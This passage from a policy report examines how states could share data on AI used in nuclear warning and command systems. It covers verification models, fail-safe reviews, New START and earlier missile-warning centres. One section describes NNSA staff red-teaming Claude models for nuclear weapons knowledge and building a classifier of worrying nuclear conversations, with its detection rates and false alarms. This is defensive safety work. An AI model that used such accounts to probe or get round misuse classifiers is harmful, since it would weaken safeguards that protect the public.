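If deterring cheating requires at least a 60 per cent chance of detection, and the inspected state can safely allow inspections with up to an 80 per cent chance, any level between the two will work. If the state can safely allow only 40 per cent, no level of inspection will satisfy both governments, even if both are sincere and want the agreement.

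The lower limit depends heavily on how quickly a cheat could succeed. In a slightly simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, which ignores the lower value of future benefits, a state will comply if:

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k*

Here λ is the chance that secret cheating succeeds in a given period, S is the benefit the state would forfeit if others found out, G is what it would gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The part in square brackets is the chance that others find out, either because the cheating succeeds and becomes obvious or because inspectors detect it before then. With invented values of 10 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, inspectors need at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting the cheating if its chance of success is 10 per cent per period. If its chance of success is 20 per cent, they need about an 88 per cent chance of detecting it.

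The upper limit on what states can share depends on what other secrets are in the same place. Between the world wars, the naval powers could agree to limit battleships without inspections because spies could easily see the ships in the dockyards. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could switch to building warplanes, so aircraft limits would have needed intrusive inspections, which Britain feared would expose what the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard".

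States can sometimes make an agreement possible by changing the method of inspection. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet or American missile site at any time, but later realised it could not accept this itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections instead. The Americans had also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman treat the changed Soviet view of military secrecy as equally important. Vaynman has since argued more generally that domestic political change can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*.

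Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much spending this one problem caused. The cases support the basic mechanism, though Coe and Vaynman chose them and interpreted the records with their theory in mind.

### Where nuclear AI falls

Software is close to the worst case for an agreement that limits what rivals may do. Its owner can copy it to many sites and replace it within hours, and much of it looks like civilian software. States also do not want to restrict valuable civilian uses of a technology, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*. A limit on software would therefore need more inspection. But nuclear software runs beside some of a state's most valuable secrets, such as what its sensors can detect and how it sends launch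 orders, so the state can safely allow very little.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* reaches the same conclusion on more technical grounds. Inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing unless they see the code running on it, and a determined government could disguise the purpose of that code. The article calls limits on military AI "fundamentally unverifiable". Coe and Vaynman's model may even understate the difficulty, because it assumes that a state which cheats successfully will reveal its new power in order to bargain with it, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimetr secret after building it.

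Data-sharing need not enforce a ban. A government that reports last year's false alarms makes no promise about next year, so a later software change does not make the report false. It does make the report less useful, because the version described may no longer be in service. The error rate of an old rule-based program that engineers seldom alter could stay informative for years, while that of a language model that its supplier updates every few months could be out of date before the reviewers finish.

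How much can be shared also depends on who receives it. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the upper limit comes from the danger that a rival will exploit what it learns. A cleared reviewer from the same country has no such motive, though a reviewer can still leak a secret or have it stolen. A country can therefore share more with its own reviewers than with an enemy. Between enemies, a third party could in principle see everything and report only whether a state had complied, but both sides would have to trust it to be fair and to keep out spies. Iraq had reason to distrust inspectors, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

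### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson are more optimistic about third parties. They start from what they call a "disclosure dilemma", in which a government has evidence that another state has broken a rule. Publishing the evidence would help to enforce the rule but would also reveal how the government got it. In 1978, for example, American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. They recognised that publicity would help other countries to act against the programme, but kept the information to themselves.

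A government could try to publish its conclusion without the sensitive details. Carnegie and Carson think this usually fails, because other states know that the government has an interest in the outcome and cannot check its claim. The government could instead share the evidence in confidence with an international body that can keep secrets. The body's own experts would compare the evidence with other information, and the body would publish their conclusions. This works only if states believe that the body is impartial and discreet. Its security does not have to be perfect. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few countries to hack into some of its systems, but the arrangement still kept the information from most others.

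The clearest nuclear evidence concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) collected data on the intelligence that states gave the agency and studied every known case of a country pursuing nuclear weapons. They found that after the IAEA improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The increase in sharing is more relevant here. It is also easier to attribute to the reforms, because the end of the Cold War helped make them possible and also changed many other things that could affect the number of suspected facilities. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, agrees that effective verification depends on shared intelligence, but warns that sharing creates risks for the agencies that give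 it and the organisations that receive it.

This is hard to apply to nuclear AI because states gave the IAEA secrets about other countries, usually rivals, whereas the most useful data on nuclear AI concern the holder's own systems. Carnegie and Carson expect states to withhold anything that incriminates themselves or their friends. Better protection makes sharing less risky, but states would still need a reason to share.

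Their work on trade is a closer parallel. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry, Canada withheld much of the information that could have helped to clear it. They report that companies' sensitive data became more common in World Trade Organization disputes after the organization adopted better confidentiality rules. A nuclear state wrongly suspected of automating its launches would be in much the same position. It would gain from proving its innocence, as long as the proof did not reveal its command procedures.

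A state with something to hide would presumably decline to take part. Others might read its refusal as an admission, though Saddam's refusals show how wrong such a reading can be. Interests also differ within a government. The Soviet military gained from secrecy that its political leaders decided they could do without, and a programme office that a high error rate would embarrass may have different interests from the legislature that funds it. The premise that the holder gains enough from sharing is therefore the weakest of the four when sharing is voluntary. It matters less inside a country where a legislature or president can order a review.

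Secrecy also makes organisations harder to hold to account. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* reported that the IAEA's policy on disclosing documents had remained secret for 19 years. Hibbs (2012) complained in *Intel Inside* that specialists had spent a decade changing the agency's inspection system without properly explaining the changes to member states. An organisation that reviewed nuclear AI would need to publish its methods and rules even if it could not publish its evidence.

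### Which data to share

"Nuclear AI data" is too broad a category for any decision, because the balance between usefulness and danger varies so much within it. The table ranks six types of data for a researcher who wants to know whether a system is safe to rely on. No one has measured the usefulness or danger of each type, so the order is a judgement, and particular cases will differ.

| Type of data | Research value (1 = highest) | Harm if leaked (1 = highest) | Main use | Main danger |
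|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and policies | 6 | 6 | Finding out which actions a person must take | Less freedom to be ambiguous |
| Testing standards | 5 | 5 | Judging what a "pass" means | Reveals conditions that nobody tests |
| Incident summaries | 3 | 4 | Learning how failures happen in the whole system | Reveals faults that engineers have not fixed |
| Error rates | 2 | 3 | Comparing a new system with an old one | Reveals which sensors are weak |
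| Raw sensor data | 1 | 2 | Repeating tests and designing new ones | Reveals what the sensors can and can't detect |
| Model weights | 4 | 1 | Investigating why a model made an error | Lets an attacker practise fooling the model |

Definitions and policies have the least research value because they contain no evidence of performance. They would still be worth publishing because pledges of human control are so vague. Testing standards can add more than expected, as Strategic Command's partly released instruction did.

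Error rates need the most careful handling, because their place in the table depends on how detailed they are. A yearly total of false alarms for a whole warning network would probably help an attacker very little. If the same total were broken down by satellite, season and type of missile, an attacker could use it to choose the best time and place to attack. The rate at which a system misses missiles in tests is more dangerous to disclose than its false alarm rate, and reviewers may have good reason never to publish it.

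Raw sensor data would let researchers check someone else's figures, but would also expose the sensors' limits. Model weights are the most dangerous to lose because an attacker could run a copy in private, try millions of inputs and keep the ones that fooled it. For a language model trained on classified documents, a thief might also recover some of the text. Yet weights are of limited use for judging reliability without realistic data to run through them. It would be safer to let reviewers submit tests to be run on the sensor data and weights than to give them copies.

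Incident summaries perhaps offer the best balance between sharing and secrecy. They can cover faults outside the AI itself, and disclosing them becomes less dangerous once engineers have fixed the faults. Hart and Goldwater's report on the American false warnings came out within months of the June 1980 alarms, during the Cold War.

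## Cleared reviewers and independent reviews inside one country

A cleared reviewer is an expert from outside a programme with a security clearance to examine it. The United States has used cleared reviewers for decades to check its warheads and its nuclear command system. No government appears to have published such a review devoted to nuclear AI. The case for one therefore depends on how earlier reviews worked, and on a recent project in which an American nuclear agency and an AI company tested software together while keeping their secrets from each other.

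### How an outsider gets to see secrets

Suppose Congress wants to know whether a new AI filter for missile warnings makes more mistakes than the program it replaces. Someone first has to put the question in writing. A Department of Defense memo requires the Pentagon's advisory committees to work from such written terms of reference unless a law or the President provides otherwise. Reviewers need to see fewer secrets if the question is narrow, but if they looked only at the filter, they would miss a fault elsewhere in the system, like the one behind the 1979 alarm.

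The reviewers then need clearances. Investigators look into their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which can take months. Once cleared, the reviewers read the records in guarded rooms without their phones, and their notes stay there. To check the filter, they might choose a sample of recorded events, watch staff run both programs on it, and question the engineers about the differences.

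At the end of a review, the cleared reviewers write a classified report for whoever ordered it and usually a shorter one for the public. Security officers remove anything secret from the public version. A redacted report from the DoD Inspector General (2024), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, gives an example of what can be published. It deals partly with independent verification and validation, in which people who did not write a program check that it works. The inspectors wanted the Air Force to improve its guidance on such checks in its safety manual for nuclear weapon software. A legislator could use that finding, and publishing it seems unlikely to help an enemy.

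### Who chooses the reviewers and who controls the report

The United States has several kinds of outside reviewer, and they differ most in how much control the agency under review keeps.

| Reviewer | Who chooses the members | What they can see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON, a group of mostly university scientists | Existing members choose new ones, but an agency sets the question and pays | The secrets that the agency opens for that question | Some reports and summaries, if the agency agrees |
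| National Academies committee | The Academies, which publish the names | Public material, and secret material if the sponsor arranges it | Normally a full report, sometimes a shortened one |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditors of Congress | The GAO assigns its own staff, usually at the request of Congress | Agency records, to which the law gives it a right, though agencies have disputed access to intelligence | A report after a security check, or only a briefing to Congress |
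| Fail-safe review | The Secretary of Defense | Nuclear weapons, command and warning systems | A redacted report from the first review, and very little from the second |

JASON, which has advised the government since 1960, showed in 2006 how a cleared group can draw a public conclusion from secret data. It reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how the plutonium cores of warheads age, and a public summary reported that most types should last at least a century. Legislators could use that figure in the debate about building new cores without seeing any warhead designs.

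An Academies committee can publish more freely, but still with limits. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) is an abbreviated report because the full text turned out to contain "Controlled Unclassified Information", which is sensitive but not legally secret. The Academies released an even shorter version in 2023 and restored some of the missing text a year later.

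Auditors have the strongest position because they work for the legislature. Their 1981 report on NORAD's computers was public and highly critical. But Congress can also choose not to require a written report. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the House once voted to require a GAO report on the savings from smaller nuclear forces, but the final law asked for a briefing instead.

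Congress can also appoint its own experts. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists with long experience of secret work to examine the safety of American warheads. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) described steps the government had already taken over fears that an accident could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. For example, the government had temporarily taken one type of short-range missile off the bombers on alert. The committee then put the panel's report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990), on public sale. If experts could discuss accidental nuclear explosions in print, they could probably also discuss many faults in warning software.

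In 2014, after misconduct among missile crews, the Pentagon ordered an internal and an external review of its nuclear forces. The reviewers interviewed more than a thousand people. The Pentagon published the external report but kept the internal one secret because it covered the readiness of the forces. In a public summary, the Pentagon said that the internal review had found "systemic problems" and that its findings were consistent with those of the external review. Outsiders can't check whether the two agree, but they can read the full external report.

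### The two American fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent review of a state's safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The first American one began at the urging of Senator Sam Nunn. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, set up the committee, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which Nunn co-founded, describes the committee's mandate in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), based on the parts of the report that the government has released. The committee had to judge whether the command system met both halves of the "always/never" requirement, look for vulnerabilities, and propose ways to reduce the risk of war through accident or miscalculation.

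Cheney's department also asked it about a lock for nuclear weapons at sea that a crew could not open without a code from higher command, and a mechanism to destroy a missile in flight after a mistaken launch. Three working groups and five study groups did much of the detailed work. To keep some independence, they took briefings from experts outside government, set up teams to challenge their own conclusions, and considered dissenting views.

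Most of the committee's findings are still secret more than thirty years later, including an entire section on reducing risks with China. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits the review with more than 50 steps to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Andreasen worked on defence policy at the National Security Council from 1993 to 2001, so he was well placed to know, but the public can confirm very few of the steps. The best evidence is for the locks. Pentagon documents from 1994 and 1995 mention plans to add them to ballistic missile submarines, and later accounts suggest the navy finished the work in 1996 or 1997.

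NTI found little about the other proposals. There is almost no public information on whether the Pentagon adopted any device for destroying missiles after launch. At least four of the committee's ideas for reducing risk also appear in a Pentagon paper from November 1991, but the committee was still working when that paper came out, so either could have influenced the other.

Congress required a second review in its defence authorisation act for 2022. The law, as Andreasen quotes it, called for an independent review of the "safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear systems, conducted in a similar way to Kirkpatrick's. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* says that the Secretary of Defense had to charter a federal advisory committee, and that the Pentagon's policy document included warning systems in the subject. The use of AI in warning systems causes some of the greatest concern.

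Much less is public about how the committee carried out the review. According to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, it ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of members, a summary or any recommendations, so it is unclear how much attention the committee gave to AI or whether anything changed afterwards. NTI has called both American reviews successful, but it campaigned for the second, and there is no public evidence to check its verdict against.

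NTI also describes the 2024 review as the first of its kind in more than thirty years, which is true only of reviews that covered all nuclear systems. A notice from the Department of Defense (2001) set up an "End-to-End Review" of nuclear command and control with about four senior members from the private sector and two serving officials. Another committee followed under the department's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control System Comprehensive Review Advisory Committee* (2008). The department later assigned a permanent task force of up to 15 people to continue the 2001 review and the work of the Drell panel. American NC3 has thus had more outside scrutiny than NTI's description suggests, though the public has seen little of the results.

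Britain relies on its own officials instead. NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) records a meeting in London in October 2024 at which British officials opposed an independent review on the American model. They said a specialist group inside the defence ministry already reviews the whole system continuously, and that the United States examines British safeguards every year under a 1958 treaty. They conceded that outsiders could in theory "review the reviewers", but worried that this would be redundant. The officials may be right about a country with only one nuclear weapon system, but Parliament can't judge, because ministers can't tell it anything about how the reviews work.

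### What a review of nuclear AI would have to examine

In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) called for "AI-informed" fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. She argued that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Her proposal needs no treaty, because each government could review its own forces and decide what to disclose. According to the European Leadership Network, NTI and its partners have promoted such reviews since 2024 at workshops in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. None of those countries has announced a review that focuses on AI.

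Kirkpatrick's committee could ask whether a submarine's missiles had a coded lock, but reviewers of AI would first have to find out where AI is used. A mandate limited to "nuclear systems" might leave out the image-sorting software that intelligence agencies use. The reviewers would need permission to trace information in a president's briefing back to the software that first selected it.

They would also have to ask questions that hardly arise with a lock:

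- Which version of the program did the testers approve, who can change it, and what changes require a new test?
- What did the developer train it on, and will the developer show that material to the reviewers?
- Does one program process both satellite and radar data, so that the two warnings are no longer independent?
- Can an enemy fool it with altered inputs or corrupted training data?
- What do officers do when it is wrong?

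Answering the last question requires experiments with people. Reviewers could give experienced officers realistic warnings under time pressure, plant some errors in the program's output, and count how many the officers catch. A second group could do the same exercise without the AI. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 policy options include a special testing regime for nuclear AI that would cover how people and machines perform together, deliberate attacks on the software, and models that run on isolated networks.

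A review every thirty years would be of little use for software that its supplier updates several times a year. A standing group could retest a system after each significant change, and a larger committee could examine the whole arrangement every few years. Much of the testing method need not be secret. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier NTI paper, recommended research on fail-safe protocols for AI and open publication of the results where security allows. University researchers could then criticise the tests, even if only cleared reviewers could run them on the real systems.

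### The nuclear agency's work with Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after American warheads, has worked with Anthropic to find out whether someone could use Claude to help build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic could not judge this alone because it lacked the secret knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous answer.

The tests began in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA staff were "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, which means attacking it with difficult questions to find out how it fails. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for an advanced model. The staff later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA published the results.

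After about a year, they started to build a defence. In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA could not hand over the classified information behind its judgements, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. They therefore worked in four steps:

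1. NNSA experts used what they had learned from the tests to write a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from subjects such as nuclear power and medicine. They wrote it at a classification level that let them share it with the company.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from examples that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results.
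4. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels and suggested improvements, and the two repeated the process.

The list of warning signs was the main non-secret product the government gave the company. The company gave the government the artificial prompts and their scores. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that there were more than 300 prompts and quoted the company's explanation that using artificial ones protected users' privacy.

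In this preliminary test the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. All of its errors were therefore harmful prompts that it missed. These were 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of the whole set, so about 73 per cent of the set must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 were harmless.

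Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms will be rare in ordinary use. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms in 80 independent cases is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to almost 4 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent and one nuclear conversation in a thousand were harmful, about nine out of ten flags would be wrong.

The classifier did raise false alarms on real conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic had started with a limited share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic says that a second program, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers,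 who did not know it was running. The company concluded that the classifier worked well, but its account gives no error rates for real traffic.

This project addressed the misuse of nuclear weapons knowledge. It did not test AI in NC3, so it provides no evidence about how reliable AI would be there. The roles were also the reverse of those in a review of nuclear AI, because the agency with the secrets examined the outsider's product. The NNSA did not have to let Anthropic investigate any government system or publish criticism of one.

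The method could still be useful in the other direction. A warning centre might give outside engineers a list of the kinds of harmless event that its software misclassifies, without sharing the recordings. The engineers could invent test cases, and cleared staff could run them and return the scores. But the engineers would have no independent way to check those scores, whereas the NNSA had the expertise to check Anthropic's labels. They would need a cleared reviewer present, or a technical way to prove that the staff had run the agreed test.

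### Dependence, secrecy and disbelief

The agency under review often has considerable power over its reviewers. Under a Department of Defense memo, only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can approve members of Pentagon advisory committees, and nobody can start work before then. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON, and a contract from the NNSA kept the group going. The same year, the Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, reported that a group giving the NNSA classified advice on nuclear weapons needed a waiver to survive a White House order to cut the number of advisory committees. The 2025 charter of the NNSA's Advisory Committee for Nuclear Security describes its duties as "solely advisory", so the agency can ignore its recommendations.

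Congress can reduce this dependence by choosing some of the reviewers itself, as it did with the Drell panel, or by sending auditors. It can also demand evidence of what was done after a review. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture* describes a 2024 law that required yearly briefings on the recommendations of a commission on nuclear strategy. Legislators later proposed withholding some Pentagon money until the first briefing took place. A similar rule for fail-safe reviews would make them harder to forget, though it would not make their contents public.

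Withheld reports are a harder problem. The public still can't read most of a review that ended in 1992, and knows almost nothing about the one that ended in 2024. Before a review starts, a government could agree to publish the question, the members' names, the methods and a short verdict, whatever that verdict is. Security officers would then have to justify removing a particular number or sentence. NTI was less demanding in its recommendations for the second American review, asking for an "appropriate classification level" and oversight by Congress. This is probably easier for a defence ministry to accept, but it leaves everyone else dependent on a few legislators.

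A clearance also restricts what a university researcher can publish, because people who have seen secrets must usually submit later writing on related subjects to the government first. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. A researcher who has studied nuclear AI in a secure room may hesitate to discuss even newspaper reports about it. If every leading expert accepted a clearance, fewer people would be free to criticise the official findings. A review can avoid some of this harm by having uncleared experts design and publish the tests while a smaller cleared group runs them.

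Even the smaller group would be hard to fill, because so few people know both AI and nuclear operations. Some engineers at AI companies hold clearances, but their employers may want to sell the software under review. A mixed team can overcome the shortage. In the work on the classifier, neither the NNSA's experts nor Anthropic's staff needed the other's expertise. But such cooperation depends on good relations, and those between Anthropic and the Pentagon deteriorated in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists called that dispute a lesson for everyone who works on AI and nuclear weapons.

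A rival state has little reason to believe any of these reviews. The reviewers are citizens of the country they are examining, its government approved their access, and its security officers edited their report. Supporters of fail-safe reviews reply that the reviews can reduce risk even if rivals don't believe them. A coded lock on an American submarine, for example, makes an unauthorised launch less likely whether or not Moscow knows about it. This argument works for accidents that begin inside one country, but it does not address a rival's fear that warning sensors are wired to an automatic launch system. A public report that lists embarrassing faults may be somewhat more convincing than one that lists none, because a government would gain little by inventing faults. To convince a rival that a particular danger does not exist, a government would have to offer something the rival could check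 for itself, or a reviewer whom both sides accept.

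## Data-sharing between nuclear-armed states

Rival nuclear states have shared sensitive military data before, although no public record shows them sharing any about AI in their nuclear forces. The closest precedents are the New START treaty on nuclear arsenals, the monitoring network that supports the ban on nuclear tests, and two American-Russian missile-warning centres. States exchanged data under the treaty and through the network for many years, but one of the centres ran for a few weeks and the other never opened.

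### The year-2000 warning centre

In 1999 engineers feared that computers which stored years as two digits would fail at midnight on 31 December. The United States was fairly sure that its own missile-warning system would keep working, but less sure about Russia's. On 13 September the two countries' defence ministers agreed to set up a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. According to TerraDaily, the Americans promised to give Russian officers missile-warning information and real-time reports of other events that might cause alarm, such as aircraft straying into foreign airspace because of a computer fault.

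The warning data came mainly from long-range American radars and from satellites that detect the heat of a launch (The Washington Times, 1999). Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two US military translators (Los Angeles Times, 2000). If a launch appeared on their screens, the officers would discuss it and tell Moscow over a secure telephone line. Under the plan described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*, officers in Russia could also use the line to call their colleagues in Colorado if their own system malfunctioned.

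The main protection for the American system was distance. The Russians worked on the second floor of an office building near the base's gates, while NORAD supplied the data from its command post inside Cheyenne Mountain. The Russians could see reports from American sensors but presumably learned little about how the system produced them.

In *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, the arms-control scholar John Steinbruner writes that eighteen Russian officers took part in the shared warning watch at the centre between 21 December 1999 and 16 January 2000. Both sides reportedly found the experience very congenial, and the change of date caused no major problems. This showed that rival officers could share a warning watch, but did not test whether doing so would help during a serious false alarm. John Hamre, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, had said beforehand that his department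 did not really worry about missiles going off or warning systems getting false reports.

### The Joint Data Exchange Center

Both governments also wanted a permanent centre. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed in September 1998 to exchange information on missile launches, and Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a detailed memorandum in June 2000. The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, provided for a Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) in Moscow to prevent a launch in response to a false warning. In January 1995, Russian officers had briefly mistaken a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, although Norway had announced the flight in advance.

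Russia and the United States would each report the launches their warning systems detected. The reports would cover all of either country's ballistic missile launches, all space launches, and other countries' missiles if they posed a direct threat or might cause confusion. For each missile, the report would give the time and area of launch, the general class of missile, its direction, and the expected time and area of impact. Russian and American officers would run the centre jointly, under two heads with equal powers.

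Under the memorandum, each country would protect its sensors by processing their readings at home and sending only the results, without saying which sensor they came from. Neither could pass the other's information to another state or to any person without written consent, so outside researchers would probably have learned nothing from the centre.

Steinbruner doubted that such filtered data would reassure Russia enough. The reports would give a missile's direction only to the nearest degree. At a range of 10,000 kilometres, that rounding alone can move the predicted point of impact by about 55 kilometres to either side. The reports would show whether there was one object or several, but not how many. They would contain no margins of error, so an officer who noticed a mismatch with his own sensors could not tell whether it was normal. An officer would have the same problem with an AI program's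 warning if it arrived without the program's error rates.

The most reassuring arrangement Steinbruner could imagine was for both countries to share all their sensor data as it came in and interpret it with the same algorithms. In a modern system, that could mean sharing even the weights of an AI model. He argued that the United States would have to give up some secrecy to get real reassurance, and that it had not clearly accepted this.

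There was also a problem that better data could not solve. Geoffrey Forden, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a panel in about 2001 that Moscow would not rely on American information in a time of tension, according to Fox News. He thought the United States should help Russia repair its own warning system instead. The formula for updating a belief shows why he had a point:

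*Odds of attack after seeing a quiet American feed = odds before × (chance of a quiet feed during an attack ÷ chance of a quiet feed without one)*

Suppose a Russian officer sees an alarm on his own screen and thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that it is real, but the American feed shows nothing. If he is sure the Americans would doctor the feed before attacking, he would expect a quiet feed whether or not the alarm was real, so his estimate stays at 1 in 100. If he thinks there is only a 1 in 10 chance that they would manage to doctor it, his estimate falls to about 1 in 1,000. A feed about other countries' launches is easier to believe because the United States would have less reason to lie about them. This may be one reason Russian specialists wanted to begin with detailed data on a third country, such as Iran.

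The U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center never opened. It was supposed to cost $7 million and be ready by June 2001, in a renovated schoolhouse north of Moscow, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000). But the negotiators had postponed agreement on Russian taxes and customs duties and on who would be liable for any damage, and the memorandum barred construction until they had settled liability. The building was still empty when Presidents Bush and Putin first met in June 2001. A leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), shows that American and Russian lawyers were still discussing liability seven years later.

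Taxes and liability were obstacles, but probably not the whole explanation. With a deadline, the two countries had set up the Colorado centre in about three months. Steinbruner reports that neither country's security officials were keen on the 1998 agreement, that talks stopped for a time over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and that the Bush administration was more interested in missile defences than in working with Russia. Secrecy appears to have been less of an obstacle than any of these, since the filtering had already resolved most of the concerns about it.

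### New START

New START, which came into force in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Twice a year each government sent the other a database of its long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and the owner had to notify the other government when it moved one to another base or took it out of service. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year to check the entries. The two countries also exchanged telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight, from up to five test launches a year.

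Officials in the two governments saw the full data, while the public got mainly totals, such as the 1,549 Russian and 1,420 American deployed warheads declared for September 2022. Neither government could publish the other's detailed data without permission. During inspections, the host could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

Data-sharing under New START worked well for about a decade, and continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. By February 2023 the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States withheld most of its own data in response, although both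 governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on numbers. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. At a workshop five days later, the Federation of American Scientists recorded the view that the world might be entering "unknown territory" again.

New START covered objects that both countries could count and, to a large extent, observe with their own satellites. If the database listed ten missiles at a base and inspectors found eleven, they had evidence of a false declaration. The treaty did not cover the software in warning or command systems, and nothing in it would have revealed whether either country had added AI to them.

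### The test-ban data centre and its access scheme

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. But its preparatory organisation in Vienna already runs most of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories. The network detects tremors, underwater sounds and low-frequency sound in the air, and tests air samples for radioactive particles.

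Stations digitally sign their data so that tampering can be detected, then send the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The centre gives the raw data and its own lists of events to any country that has signed the treaty and wants them. It leaves each government to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, so the organisation can serve rivals without having to accuse any of them.

Researchers outside government can also get free access to archived recordings through a system called the virtual Data Exploitation Centre. They first describe their project to the organisation and sign a contract that restricts how they use the data and whether they can pass them on. Marine scientists, for example, have used recordings from the network's underwater microphones to identify a previously unknown population of pygmy blue whales in the Indian Ocean. This is the only one of the four precedents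 in which scientists outside government could examine much of the underlying data, rather than totals that governments had chosen to release.

The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and it has kept operating despite bad relations between its members. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but remained a signatory and kept its stations in the network. The network still depends on host countries to send data. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile test site killed several people, some Russian radiation-monitoring stations temporarily stopped sending data. Russian officials said that supplying the data was voluntary.

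### Why some exchanges worked

The test-ban network has probably lasted because its instruments record the natural world and are not part of anyone's weapons. A government that sends a seismic recording to Vienna reveals little about its own forces unless it has just tested a bomb, which is also why scientists can have access to the data. The 2019 episode fits this explanation, since the data stopped when they might have revealed something about a Russian weapon.

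New START's data were much more sensitive, but each government received the same kind of information as it gave and could check it. These incentives to share lasted only as long as both governments wanted the treaty to work. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 despite the treaty's long record, and a similar exchange on nuclear AI would be just as vulnerable to a serious dispute.

The two warning centres had similar purposes, but only the one in Colorado opened. It was temporary, used space on an existing base and needed no new legal regime. For JDEC, the governments had to agree on a building, taxes and liability in a country with different laws. Anyone who wants a permanent exchange should therefore settle these issues before announcing it, while leaders still have a political reason to overrule their officials.

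Data on nuclear AI would most resemble JDEC's, because both concern the reliability of warning, but they would be even harder to check. A rival's satellites can show whether a reported launch took place, but not whether the reporting country's software mistook it for an attack. As a partial remedy, the two countries could start with harmless events that both observed, such as space launches, and each describe how its system classified them. Both could then confirm that the events were real and compare their accounts, although a government could still leave out its most embarrassing errors.

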